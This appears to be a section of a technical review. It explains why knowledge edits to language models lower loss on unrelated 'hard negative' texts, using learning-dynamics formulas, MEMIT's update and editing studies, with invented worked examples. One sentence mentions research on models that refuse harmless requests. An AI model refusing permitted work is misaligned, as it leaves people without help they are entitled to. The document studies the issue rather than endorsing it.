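Wiegreffe and colleagues measured both parts on multiple-choice questions, using six language models from the GPT-3 era. They added up the probabilities a model gave to the listed answers, which corresponds to the probability of the answer type. They then checked whether the right answer was the most probable of these, which depends only on the choice.

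On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the models gave the listed answers a total probability of about 0% when the prompt contained neither the question nor the answers. Adding only the list of answers to the prompt raised the total to 67% on average. Accuracy was between 24% and 30% with or without the list, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question as well raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points but the total probability by only 3. So the models used the list to tell what an answer should look like and the question to help choose one.

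For GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, prompts that put more probability on the listed answers tended to produce lower accuracy on MMLU (a rank correlation of −0.84 for both). For FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, the correlation was +1.00. Only the prompts varied, while the weights stayed fixed. The results therefore show that a model can put more probability on the listed answers without becoming more accurate, but they don't show that editing a model has this effect.

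Training changes the weights, and there too the probability of a right answer is a poor guide to its lead over the alternatives. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families, including Pythia. They computed the probability of the right answer among all possible continuations, then divided it by the total probability of the available options:

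p(right answer among the options) = p(right answer) / sum of p(option) over all options

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the unrestricted log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with the amount of computation used in training for about 90% of the questions. After the division, this was true of only about 40%. As a model grows or trains for longer, wrong options can gain probability along with the right one, so the right answer can become steadily more likely without becoming easier to pick out.

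### Learning the distribution before the facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed these two kinds of learning happening one after the other. They invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current location. They then trained a language model with 44 million parameters on short biographies of these people.

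Each sentence gives the person's name and indicates the attribute before stating its value, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". A model that has learned the person's attributes can therefore predict the value perfectly. To measure knowledge rather than memory of particular sentences, Zucchet and colleagues wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing.

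They compared the model's loss with a no-knowledge baseline, the best loss that a model can reach if it knows which values are possible but nothing about any individual. If an attribute has n equally likely values, such a model gives each a probability of 1/n and has a loss of ln n. The baseline is the average over the six attributes:

no-knowledge baseline = (1/6) × (ln n₁ + ln n₂ + … + ln n₆)

Two of the attributes are places, each chosen from 800 cities. There are 200 universities, 100 fields of study, 500 companies and about 75,000 birth dates. These counts give a baseline of about 6.8 nats.

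Learning the possible values can lower the loss a lot by itself. If a city's name is a single token, a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a typical size, would have a loss of 10.4 nats on it. Spreading the probability evenly over only the 800 cities would lower the loss to 6.7 nats, without any information about where anyone was born.

Zucchet and colleagues found three phases of training. The loss fell to the no-knowledge baseline very early, then stayed there for a long time while the model's accuracy on individual people remained near zero. Finally, the model began to connect people with their attributes, and the loss fell below the baseline. The plateau lengthened nearly in proportion to the number of people. The same pattern appeared with other learning rates, with models of 163 and 400 million parameters, and with a recurrent architecture.

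The attention modules are part of the cause. Early on, the model attends mostly to the words that indicate the attribute, such as "native of", and less to the person's name. It can then learn that a city should follow, but it learns about the person more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model further along in training. The plateau disappeared when they used patterns from after the plateau. Patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps made learning slower than the patterns of an untrained model did.

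Edits involve a similar imbalance. All 119 canonical examples about capitals give evidence that a city follows "The capital of X is", but only one of them concerns Mauritius. The comparison is imperfect because Zucchet and colleagues trained their model from scratch, while an edited model already predicts fairly well where city names occur, so an edit can only adjust the probability it assigns to them.

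Zucchet and colleagues' results also give a reason to expect the opposite effect. Once the model had learned about some people, it gave confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, so its loss on them rose above the baseline. When they finetuned it on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. An edit about some chief executives could therefore raise the choice loss for others, such as the head of WeWork. The total loss would then fall only if the type loss fell by more than the choice loss rose.

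### Default answers to unfamiliar questions

A pretrained model can also learn a general answer during finetuning instead of the individual facts. In earlier work, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that finetuning on facts a model doesn't know leads it to what they call an intelligent "blind guess". This is the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar examples, whatever the question:

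P_unf = the distribution P that minimises the sum of L(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples i

In this formula, sᵢ is the training answer for example i and L is the loss. For ordinary finetuning, the solution is the frequency of each answer among the unfamiliar examples.

Kang and colleagues tested this by finetuning Llama 2 7B on two versions of a training set from MMLU. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by the original model's loss on the right answer. In the first version, the right answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. In the second, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. Both finetuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while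 the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

They repeated the test with TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave this answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random. It gave the answer equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The default answer therefore depended on which training questions it was paired with, not just on how common it was.

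On the company dataset, a model that guessed blindly would give each of the 86 executives in the training set a probability of 1/86, or about 1.2%, after any company's name. Its training loss would be about 4.5 nats per example, although it could not match any executive to a company. Since 1.2% is below the 5% threshold, the success rate on the generalisation set would not change. This resembles the Backpack results, where finetuning often had little effect on the success rate.

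But a blind guess over the training answers can't lower the loss on the hard negatives by itself. Sandeep Mathrani is not among the 86 executives, so moving probability to their names doesn't help predict his, and may make his less likely. The update must also generalise from the names in the training set to other names of the same type. Kang and colleagues didn't test this step, because their default answers were letters and phrases that the models had seen in training.

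In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama models on questions about places, which is closer to the company and country edits. The original model gave high probability to common filler words, so before comparing its predictions with those of a finetuned model, they took the finetuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens and rescaled both models' probabilities to add up to one over these ten. This removes most of the change in type loss and leaves the choice among plausible answers.

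Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples. With 1,920 examples, Llama 3 8B scored up to 14% lower on held-out questions about the same ten topics. As the training set grew, the difference between the two models' rescaled predictions shrank at first, then increased sharply, especially when the original model barely knew the training facts. After training on 1,920 examples of facts it had never answered correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 1.8% of the comparable test questions correctly. Its accuracy on the best-known facts was 83%, compared with 93% after training on well-known facts.

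Ye and colleagues also found that they could undo up to 90% of the parameter updates without harming accuracy, and that doing so sometimes improved it. Most of the change in the weights therefore did not store facts. Some of it may have taught the model the format of an answer, but their experiment doesn't show what the unneeded updates did.

### Adapting to a style

As with answer types, a model can predict a text better by adapting to its genre, because much of the wording depends on style. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a passage has 100 tokens, of which 80 reflect its style and five are names. If an edit makes each style token 5% more likely, the loss on the passage falls by 3.9 nats. If each name also becomes 20% less likely, the loss rises by only 1.1 nats. The perplexity of the passage falls by about 3%, although the model has become worse at predicting the names, the only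 part that requires factual knowledge.

Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, measured such a difference between kinds of words. They compared each token's log-probability under a Llama 2 model and under a version trained further on medical text. The tokens came from treatment plans that a newer model wrote with the help of both Llama 2 models. They sorted 280 common tokens into categories by hand.

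The medical training raised the probability of words typical of clinical notes, such as reporting verbs and cautious phrases. For diagnoses, gynaecological terms and the roots of medical words, the average difference was close to zero. Ronaghi and colleagues concluded that the clinical model mainly changes how medical knowledge is expressed. But terms for clinical assessments and decisions also became more likely, and these are not purely a matter of style. The model could also have learned more about diagnoses while the average stayed near zero, if a diagnosis became more likely for the right patients and less likely for the wrong ones.

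A rise in overall accuracy can also hide a decline in accuracy on names. *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) reports an optimisation run on a finetuned model, Qwen3.5-4B. The share of tokens predicted correctly rose from 45.4% to 48.1%. Structural tokens contributed 59% of the gain, and frequent tokens 85%. Among tokens that resemble names, the model lost 219 more correct predictions than it gained. These results come from a single model, and the paper treats them as an initial probe.

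Word lists separate style from content only roughly. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined which predictions change most when a model learns to reason through reinforcement learning. "The" was among the most common tokens where predictions had changed a lot, but in the great majority of places where it occurred, they had hardly changed. The same word can be routine in one sentence and mark a decision in another, so an average over a category of words may be a poor guide to a particular context.

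For the hard negatives, style probably matters less than answer type. The score covers only the ending of each text, so adapting to the style of the whole passage could lower the score only by making the ending more likely. This could happen if the model came to expect a name where it had previously expected a longer description.

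## How an update for one fact reaches other texts

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an edit that raises the probability of "Tokyo" after one prompt also changes the probabilities of words after other prompts. For both finetuning and MEMIT, a formula gives the size of this spillover, which depends mainly on how similar the model's internal representations of the two prompts are.

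### One step of finetuning

Ren and Sutherland presented the formula for gradient methods at the ICLR conference in 2025, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives it in full. Suppose a model takes one training step on a prompt x with the target y. On another prompt x′, the log-probabilities π of all possible next tokens change by

Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

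Here η is the learning rate, the size of the step. The formula leaves out terms of order η², so it is accurate only for small steps. The three factors are easiest to follow from right to left.

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the target on the training prompt. If the model assigns the target token a probability of 0.4, the gap for that token is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The minus sign in the formula turns this into an upward push of 0.6. Every other token gets a downward push equal to its current probability. The gap and the pushes shrink as the model learns the target.

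K measures how similarly the model's weights affect the raw token scores for the two prompts. K is large, and the push carries over, when both prompts' scores depend on the same weights in the same way, and it is close to zero when they depend on different weights. Ren illustrates this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 makes the answer "4" more probable for a picture of a 9, but has almost no effect for a picture of a 0.

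A keeps the probabilities on the test prompt adding up to one. It subtracts the average change in score, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. A token therefore becomes more probable only if its score rises by more than this average.

K is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. A model computes each token's score by comparing an internal vector for the prompt with a fixed output vector for the token. When training moves the prompt's vector towards the output vector of "Tokyo", it also raises the score of any token with a similar output vector. City names probably have similar output vectors, since they occur in similar places in text, so an edit about Japan's capital can also raise the score of "Kyoto".

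The table below shows one step with a learning rate of 0.1. The training prompt is "The capital of Japan is", with the target "Tokyo", and the test prompt is the passage about travellers who love old temples. For simplicity, "other cities" and "other words" each count as one token. The probabilities and the entries of K are invented. K is 2 between a city and itself, 1 between two different cities, 1 between "other words" and itself, and 0 between a city and "other words".

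| | Probability on training prompt | Push | Change in score on test prompt | Probability on test prompt | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.10 | 0.09 | +0.11 |
| Kyoto | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.03 | 0.15 | +0.04 |
| Other cities | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.03 | 0.06 | +0.04 |
| Other words | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.04 | 0.70 | −0.03 |

The training example pushes "Kyoto" down, yet the loss of "Kyoto" on the test prompt falls by 0.04 nats because raising "Tokyo" also raises "Kyoto". "Tokyo" gains more, so the margin of "Kyoto" over "Tokyo" shrinks by 0.07.

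The result depends on how much probability the model already gives to cities on the training prompt. Suppose it gives "Tokyo" 0.75 there and the other words 0.05. The upward push on "Tokyo" is then 0.25, which is too small to offset the downward pushes on the other cities, and the loss on "Kyoto" rises by 0.003 nats. An edit therefore helps other names of the same type mainly while the model is still learning to predict such a name.

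Each statement about a capital raises the probability of a different city most, but all of them raise the probability of city names in general, and this effect adds up over many training examples. The company examples could raise the probability of people's names in the same way, including names outside the training set.

Ren extends the formula to answers of several tokens by summing the effects of each token in the training answer. This works because training uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens instead of its own predictions. The sum soon becomes unwieldy. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests, considers only the first token of the response.

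### Other answers during finetuning

Ren also finetuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses. For 500 of the prompts, he tracked how the probabilities of other responses changed over many steps.

Rephrased versions of the training response became more likely at first and less likely later, while ungrammatical texts became steadily less likely. Ren attributes this to two opposing effects. Training on a response also raises the probability of similar responses, but probabilities must sum to one, so a more likely training response leaves less probability for the others. As the model's predictions get closer to the training response, the first effect weakens until it no longer offsets the second.

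The closest parallel to a hard negative in this experiment is a preferred response from the test set, which the model never saw in training. Its likelihood also rose and then fell, though it generally began to fall later than the likelihood of an unrelated English sentence written by ChatGPT. Text of the same kind as the training data can therefore become more likely for a while even when it doesn't answer the prompt. Hewitt and colleagues kept their edits small to stay under the cap on general loss, so their models may have been in this early phase, when likelihood is still rising. They published no measurements taken during training that could confirm this.

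The likelihood of responses to other training prompts kept rising throughout, even when those responses followed the wrong prompt. Ren suggests that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model reuses a phrase that was right in another context. However, the model had trained on those responses, whereas the answers to most hard negatives never appear as training targets.

The formula describes a single step, and K changes as the weights change. To extend his account to longer training, Ren assumes that the ranking of prompts by similarity stays fairly stable. In the digit classifier, the ranking was fairly stable for most of training.

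### MEMIT's update and overlapping keys

MEMIT changes the last weight matrix of an MLP module, which turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. For each edit i, kᵢ is the key of the subject's last token and rᵢ is the change in value that would lead the model to the edit target. MEMIT looks for the change Δ to the matrix that minimises

Σᵢ ‖Δkᵢ − rᵢ‖² + λ × E‖Δk‖²

The sum is small if every edited key produces its new value. The last term is a penalty for disturbing other keys. It averages the change in value over keys from a sample of ordinary text, and λ sets how much this counts. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, give the solution (they are a different team from the one that finetuned Llama models on questions about places):

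Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the edited keys, and those of R are the changes rᵢ. C₀ is λ × E[kkᵀ], which measures how strongly the keys of ordinary text vary in each direction. MEMIT solves this problem for each layer, from the lowest to the highest, and each time divides the remaining change equally among the layers that are left.

The same equation gives the effect on any other text. If a token has the key k, its value changes by Δk. With a single edit, this is

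Δk = r₁ × (k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k) / (1 + k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k₁)

Every other key thus receives the change meant for the edited key, scaled by how much the two keys overlap. The factor C₀⁻¹ gives little weight to overlap in directions common in ordinary text, because changes there would disturb many other texts.

Suppose keys have only two directions, and C₀ is 4 in the common direction and 0.25 in the rare one. If the edited key is (1, 1), it receives 81% of the intended change. The key (1, 0), which shares only the common direction, receives 5%, while (0, 1), which shares only the rare direction, receives 76%.

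The edit therefore affects a hard negative to the extent that the keys of its tokens overlap with the edited keys. The passage about Japan's temples contains the word "Japan", so if MEMIT edited the key for "Japan", the passage will receive most of the change that leads to "Tokyo". The passage about WeWork contains no edited company, so it is affected only to the extent that WeWork's key overlaps with the keys of the companies in the training set. The resulting change would be a mixture of the changes for many different executives.

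Editing many similar facts together can make such a mixture strong, because the update can store most of what the edits have in common and little of what is specific to each fact. Suppose each of 119 edited keys is the sum of a part they all share and a part of its own. All these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and C₀ is 10 in every direction. A key that consists only of the shared part then receives 92% of the average of the 119 changes, whereas with a single edit it would receive 8% of that edit's change. Each edited key receives only 9% of the difference between its own change and the average.

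If the average change favours city names in general, it would produce the result Hewitt and colleagues observed with MEMIT, where the model learned few capitals but its loss on hard negatives fell. The numbers are again invented, and Hewitt and colleagues did not publish the overlap between keys. But the keys probably share a large part in their standard version of MEMIT, because every key about capitals comes from the word "is" at the end of the opening.

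### Priming

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured how far the effect of a single text spreads. They used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate 1,320 short texts built around 12 keywords, three each from the themes of colours, places, jobs and foods. Each keyword appears in 110 texts, which range from true statements to randomly ordered words. One text claims that cold air gathers in the centre of hurricanes, and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

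In a separate experiment for each text, they inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight samples, while the model was also training on other material. Then they gave the model openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is". The priming score is the keyword's probability after such an opening, divided by its probability there before training, averaged over the openings:

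priming score = average of (probability after training / probability before training)

After learning the hurricane text, the model used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker when the opening had a different theme, such as countries or jobs. This fits the idea that an update spreads through similarity between prompts.

Sun and colleagues measured eight properties before training, and the keyword's probability in its own text best predicted priming. Keywords with a probability below about one in 1,000 spread to other contexts, while more probable ones spread very little. The pattern held for PALM-2 (at two sizes), Gemma and Llama models.

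The gap G explains part of this, since a more surprising target produces a larger update. But G can't explain the threshold within a single step, because it is 0.999 at a target probability of 0.001 and still 0.99 at 0.01. The length of training probably matters more. A target that starts at a lower probability needs large updates for more steps, and each update can also change the model's predictions on other texts.

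The spread is also partly avoidable. Sun and colleagues used two methods that reduced priming by 50–95% while the models still learned the texts. One adds intermediate wording that makes the keyword less surprising, and the other discards the largest weight updates.

Priming measures how much more probable the trained word becomes, whereas loss on hard negatives falls only if other words become more probable. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the score to related terms in future work, which could show whether learning "vermilion" also raises the probability of "mauve". The score is also a ratio, so a large value need not mean that other answers lose much. If a keyword's probability rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, it scores 1,000, but the other words together lose only 0.1% of their probability.

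### When the edit target crowds out right answers

After a strong edit, the target's probability can rise far higher than that. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, call this editing overfit. A model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft may also answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, even though the answer can't be a person. On such questions, the average probability of the edit target in GPT-J rose from 0.27% before editing to 41% after an edit with ROME, the single-fact method that preceded MEMIT.

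Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called EVOKE from existing editing datasets to see which prompts trigger the error. It checks whether an edit succeeded and includes four tests in which the edit target is the wrong answer. The table gives GPT-J's average probabilities on these four tests before and after single edits with MEMIT. The examples assume the false edit about Microsoft.

| Test | Example | Edit target | Right answer |
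|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, another relation | When was Microsoft founded? | 0.63% → 33.45% | 6.95% → 2.90% |
| Another subject, same relation | Who is the founder of Amazon? | 0.31% → 0.95% | 9.43% → 9.10% |
| Reasoning from the edit | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 0.27% → 25.80% | 5.20% → 18.49% |
| Edit repeated before another question | Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs. Who is the founder of Amazon? | 4.60% → 18.30% | 17.08% → 14.77% |

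In the reasoning test, the right answer is the one that follows from the edit, so the rise in its probability is a success. In the other tests, the right answer became less probable, and its probability fell most when the prompt contained the edited subject.

The remedies Zhang and colleagues tried also suggest that the subject is the cause. MEMIT did worse on all four tests when they added reworded versions of the edited statement to the training material, and better on all four when they added other facts about the same subject. Rewordings still pair the subject with the same answer, whereas other facts train the model on different answers for that subject.

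In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced part of the error to the attention modules. They edited single facts in GPT-J with ROME and tested the model on prompts that mention the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, the model might answer "New York" when asked for the tower's colour. On questions about other facts about the same subject, the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the edit target in 80% of cases before the edit and 12% after it.

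They found that some attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module, took too much information from the last token of the edited subject, which they call attention drift. The edit target tended to be more probable when attention changed more, with correlations of 0.62 on questions about another relation and 0.49 on questions that followed a repetition of the edit. The size of the edited representation was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.01.

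To test whether the drift causes the error, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. This reduced the probability of the edit target by 54% on one of the two tests and by 90% on the other, and made the right answers more probable. The edited information was still in the model, but it had less influence on the final token.

Attention drift could affect the country hard negatives. In the passage about Kyoto, a model that attends too strongly to "Japan" would give more probability to "Tokyo". The company hard negatives contain no edited subject for the model to attend to.

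### The same subject or the same relation

Ye and colleagues ran EVOKE on newer models. They measured how often a model gave the edit target a higher probability than the right answer, which is an error in these tests. The table shows the percentages for single edits.

| Model and method | Same subject, another relation | Another subject, same relation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 2.2 | 10.4 |
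| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 72.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finetuning | 88.2 | 92.2 |
| Mistral-7B, unedited | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 70.3 | 21.2 |
| Mistral-7B, finetuning | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, unedited | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MEMIT | 75.3 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, finetuning | 91.7 | 93.1 |

After editing with MEMIT, the target scored higher than the right answer in 70–75% of cases for another relation of the same subject, but in only 18–21% for another subject. Subtracting the unedited models' error rates leaves an increase of 68–71 percentage points for the same subject and 5–8 for another subject.

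Ye and colleagues point out that MEMIT's update fits two rules equally well. The intended rule is to give the new answer when a prompt asks for this relation of this subject, and the other is to give it whenever the subject appears. Both fit because the key in the equation for Δ represents the subject and doesn't have to specify what the prompt asks about it.

Finetuning, by contrast, changes the model's response to the whole prompt, and the target was more probable than the right answer almost as often for other subjects as for the same one. Those edits had no limit on the size of the weight changes. When Zhang and colleagues set a limit in GPT-J, finetuning left the right answer more probable than the target in 80% of cases about other subjects, compared with 84% before editing and 10% without the limit.

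The strength of MEMIT's overfitting also depends on its settings. Ye and colleagues found that when MEMIT searches for a new representation at its usual learning rate of 0.5, it produces vectors far outside the normal range. With a rate of 0.01 and more steps, MEMIT overfitted less on all four EVOKE tests than a version with special constraints that Zhang and colleagues designed. MEMIT also limits how far the representation may move, as a multiple of its original length. Ye and colleagues used a limit of 4 in this comparison, while Hewitt and colleagues tried limits between about 0.045 and 1. The edit target should therefore crowd out other answers less in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment than in EVOKE.

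### A prediction and the company and country results

An edit can affect the loss on a hard negative in two opposite ways. It lowers the loss by making answers of the right type more likely, and raises it by making the edit target more likely, which leaves less probability for the hard negative's own answer. The first effect should be strong when the hard negative asks for the same relation as the edits, because the prompts are similar and call for the same kind of answer, and the second when it mentions an edited subject. The loss should therefore fall most for hard negatives that share the relation but not the subject.

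The company hard negatives fit this description, since they are about who heads companies outside the training set. The country hard negatives instead keep the same countries but use cities other than the capital. Under full finetuning and LoRA on the Backpack and GPT-J, the loss fell more for companies than for countries in ten of twelve comparisons. The temporal hard negatives share neither subjects nor any single relation with the edits, and their loss barely moved on GPT-J.

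This agreement is suggestive but doesn't test the prediction, because the company and country datasets also differ in answer type, in the length and style of their texts, and in how clearly the context calls for a name. The prediction also depends on a difference between subjects and relations that Ye and colleagues found with MEMIT but not with finetuning, and the twelve comparisons involve only finetuning methods. Sense finetuning also doesn't fit the prediction in the loosest ball, where it raised the loss more for companies than for countries.

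The results for MEMIT do not carry over directly either. Hewitt and colleagues' standard version edits at the end of the opening, so its effects may spread more to texts that share the relation, and less to texts that share the subject, than those of the version Ye and colleagues tested.

EVOKE doesn't directly show the predicted rise. In GPT-J, MEMIT lowered the average probability of the right answer for other subjects from 9.43% to 9.10%. Finetuning with limited weight changes instead raised it to 9.67%, but in GPT-2 XL the same method lowered it from 6.42% to 6.31%.

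The two experiments could differ because Zhang and colleagues' main results come from editing one false fact at a time, so no shared lift could build up across similar edits. Another possible reason is that the other subjects in their test, like the neighbours in CounterFact, share the edited subject's original answer. If an edit moves the musician Spike Hughes's origin from London to Philadelphia, the model is then tested on someone else from London. Training on "Philadelphia" lowers the probability of the answers the model had expected, and "London" is probably the one it had expected most.

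The measures also differ, because average probability depends mostly on answers to which a model already assigns a fairly high probability, while average loss depends heavily on those with very low probabilities. Suppose the probability of one right answer falls from 0.18 to 0.17, and that of another rises from 0.00001 to 0.00002. The average probability gets worse, falling from about 9.0% to 8.5%, but the average loss improves, falling by 0.32 nats. Most of the answers to the company hard negatives had very low probabilities under the Backpack.

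## Other explanations for the lower loss, and how to tell them apart

An edit that makes a whole answer type more likely would lower the loss on hard negatives, but other changes to the model could do the same. An edit might improve the model's recall of related facts, adapt it to the prose of the test passages, or make it less confident. The way Hewitt and colleagues chose their settings may also have favoured models with a low hard-negative loss, and some of the changes in loss are small enough to be noise.

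### Better recall of related facts

A list of 86 chief executives contains no information about who runs WeWork, but training on it could make a model better at recalling what it has already learned about companies that aren't on the list. In that case, the loss should drop mainly for answers that the original model had partly learned, and the correct executive should gain more probability than other people.

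Better recall is unlikely to explain the Backpack's results. Its training text ends in 2019, and Sandeep Mathrani became WeWork's chief executive in 2020, so the model could not have learned that fact. Its high initial loss on the company hard negatives suggests that it had learned few of the facts about other executives either. Better recall is more plausible for GPT-J, which had learned more about companies before any edit.

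Training on unfamiliar facts also tends to harm recall. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) compares finetuning on lesser-known and well-known facts, all of which the models had seen in pretraining. On three question-answering benchmarks, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B were 5–10% less accurate after finetuning on the lesser-known facts than on the well-known ones. The paper suggests that the model ignores the subject's name and gives a generic but plausible answer, which resembles Kang and colleagues' blind guess. Zucchet and colleagues, who saw old knowledge collapse during finetuning on facts about new people, reproduced the collapse in a model without attention layers. They concluded that it came mainly from changes to the feed-forward modules, the part of the network that MEMIT edits.

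However, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found a case where training on some facts greatly improved recall of others. They trained Pythia-410M on fictional capitals in two stages. The first stage varied between models, and the second taught every model the same 1,000 new capitals in plain statements. They then asked for the new capitals with two prompts that neither stage had used, "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:".

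| First stage | Average accuracy on the two new prompts |
|---|---|
| Other capitals, as statements only | 1.2% |
| Other capitals, in five forms including questions and commands | 98.5% |
| Currencies, in two forms | 94.4% |
| Other capitals with wrong answers, in the form "Capital of A: B" | 68.1% |

Even false facts can therefore teach a model how to retrieve true ones. But the gain required first-stage texts in new forms. A model trained only on statements did well only on prompts that ended like those statements. Its accuracy was 2% when only the last word matched, and 42%, 59% and 97% when the last two, three and four words matched. Hewitt and colleagues' company edits are all plain statements, while the hard negatives introduce the name with phrases such as "Led by", so a large gain in recall is unlikely. However, facts that appeared in many wordings during pretraining may behave differently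 from invented ones.

### Prose written by GPT models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated much of Hewitt and colleagues' data. If an edit raised the probability a model gives to prose in their style, it would also lower the model's loss on other passages they generated. The table below shows the source of the texts and the range of changes in hard-negative loss under full finetuning and LoRA on the Backpack and GPT-J.

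| Dataset | Training texts | Hard negatives | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Short statements | GPT models | −0.46 to 0 |
| Country | Short statements, worded by a GPT model | GPT models | −0.2 to 0 |
| Hard syntax | Short sentences | GPT models | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| Gender | Short openings | GPT models | 0 to +0.04 |
| Temporal | Paragraphs by GPT-4 | Wikipedia | 0 to +0.02 |
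| Stereoset | Short statements | A dictionary, with gaps filled by a GPT model | 0 to +2.1 |

No dataset combines long GPT-written training texts with GPT-written hard negatives. The company edits train the model only on the name that follows an opening such as "The CEO of Renault is", so there is little prose to adapt to. A GPT model also wrote the gender hard negatives, and their loss did not fall. Adaptation to GPT prose is therefore a weak explanation for the company and country results. Hewitt and colleagues did tell the GPT models to make it clear in the passages that a name was coming, but a model that learned to expect a name there would be showing the shift towards an answer type.

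In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) measured how much style can affect loss. They finetuned GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts several times, each time changing only the topic, only the style or only the facts. The difference in loss between an original and its rewrite measures how much more probable the original's topic, style or facts are under the model.

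Most of the fall in loss on the abstracts came from learning topic and style, and only a small part came from learning facts. The models learned topic and style quickly, even when LoRA limited the update to rank 1, so a model could also learn them from a small edit. But the effect was strongest in the first ten tokens of a text and much weaker after the first hundred, so it should matter less for the endings that the hard-negative score covers.

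Nobody appears to have published a direct test, but Hewitt and colleagues' data would allow one. A researcher could score a model edited on GPT-4's temporal paragraphs on the company hard negatives. If GPT prose is the cause of the lower loss, the loss should fall there too.

### Less confident predictions

An edit can also flatten a model's predictions, which moves probability from likely words to unlikely ones without changing their ranking. Suppose a model gives one executive a probability of 90%, another 9% and the right one 1%. If an edit shrinks all the log-probabilities by a tenth, as temperature scaling can, the right executive's probability rises to 1.5% and the loss falls by 0.42 nats. If the executive at 90% had been the right one, the loss would have risen by only 0.03 nats. Slight flattening could therefore lower the average loss on answers that had a low probability before the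 edit, and most of the company hard negatives were such answers.

In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) looked for such a change in ten models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three editing methods: ROME; MEND, which trains a small network to produce the weight changes; and IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. They compared the average probability of the answer with the share of correct answers. A model is underconfident if the average probability is lower.

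The table shows the average probability minus the accuracy, in percentage points, for the five models not trained on human feedback. The questions are reworded versions of the edits, from a dataset of false facts.

| Model | Before editing | ROME | MEND | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −3.2 | −10.4 | +7.2 | −7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.6 | −14.3 | +6.6 | −7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | −12.3 | −14.3 | +3.4 | −10.8 |
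| Llama-3.2-3B | −3.1 | −15.7 | −1.3 | −15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −19.1 |

After editing with ROME, for example, Llama-3-8B answered 69.0% of these questions correctly but gave the answers an average probability of only 54.7%. Confidence relative to accuracy fell in all ten models with ROME and in nine with IKE, but rose in eight with MEND, which often failed to make the edit. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that an editing method succeeds once the new answer is more probable than the others, so it doesn't need to raise that probability further.

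A weakness of the comparison is that it uses the old answers before editing and the new answers afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B got none of the old answers right, so it could not have been underconfident before the edit. The results are also for the edited facts, not hard negatives. The same is true of *CaseEdit* (2025). It reports that an edited answer gradually lost probability to other options as up to 200 unrelated edits were made with AlphaEdit.

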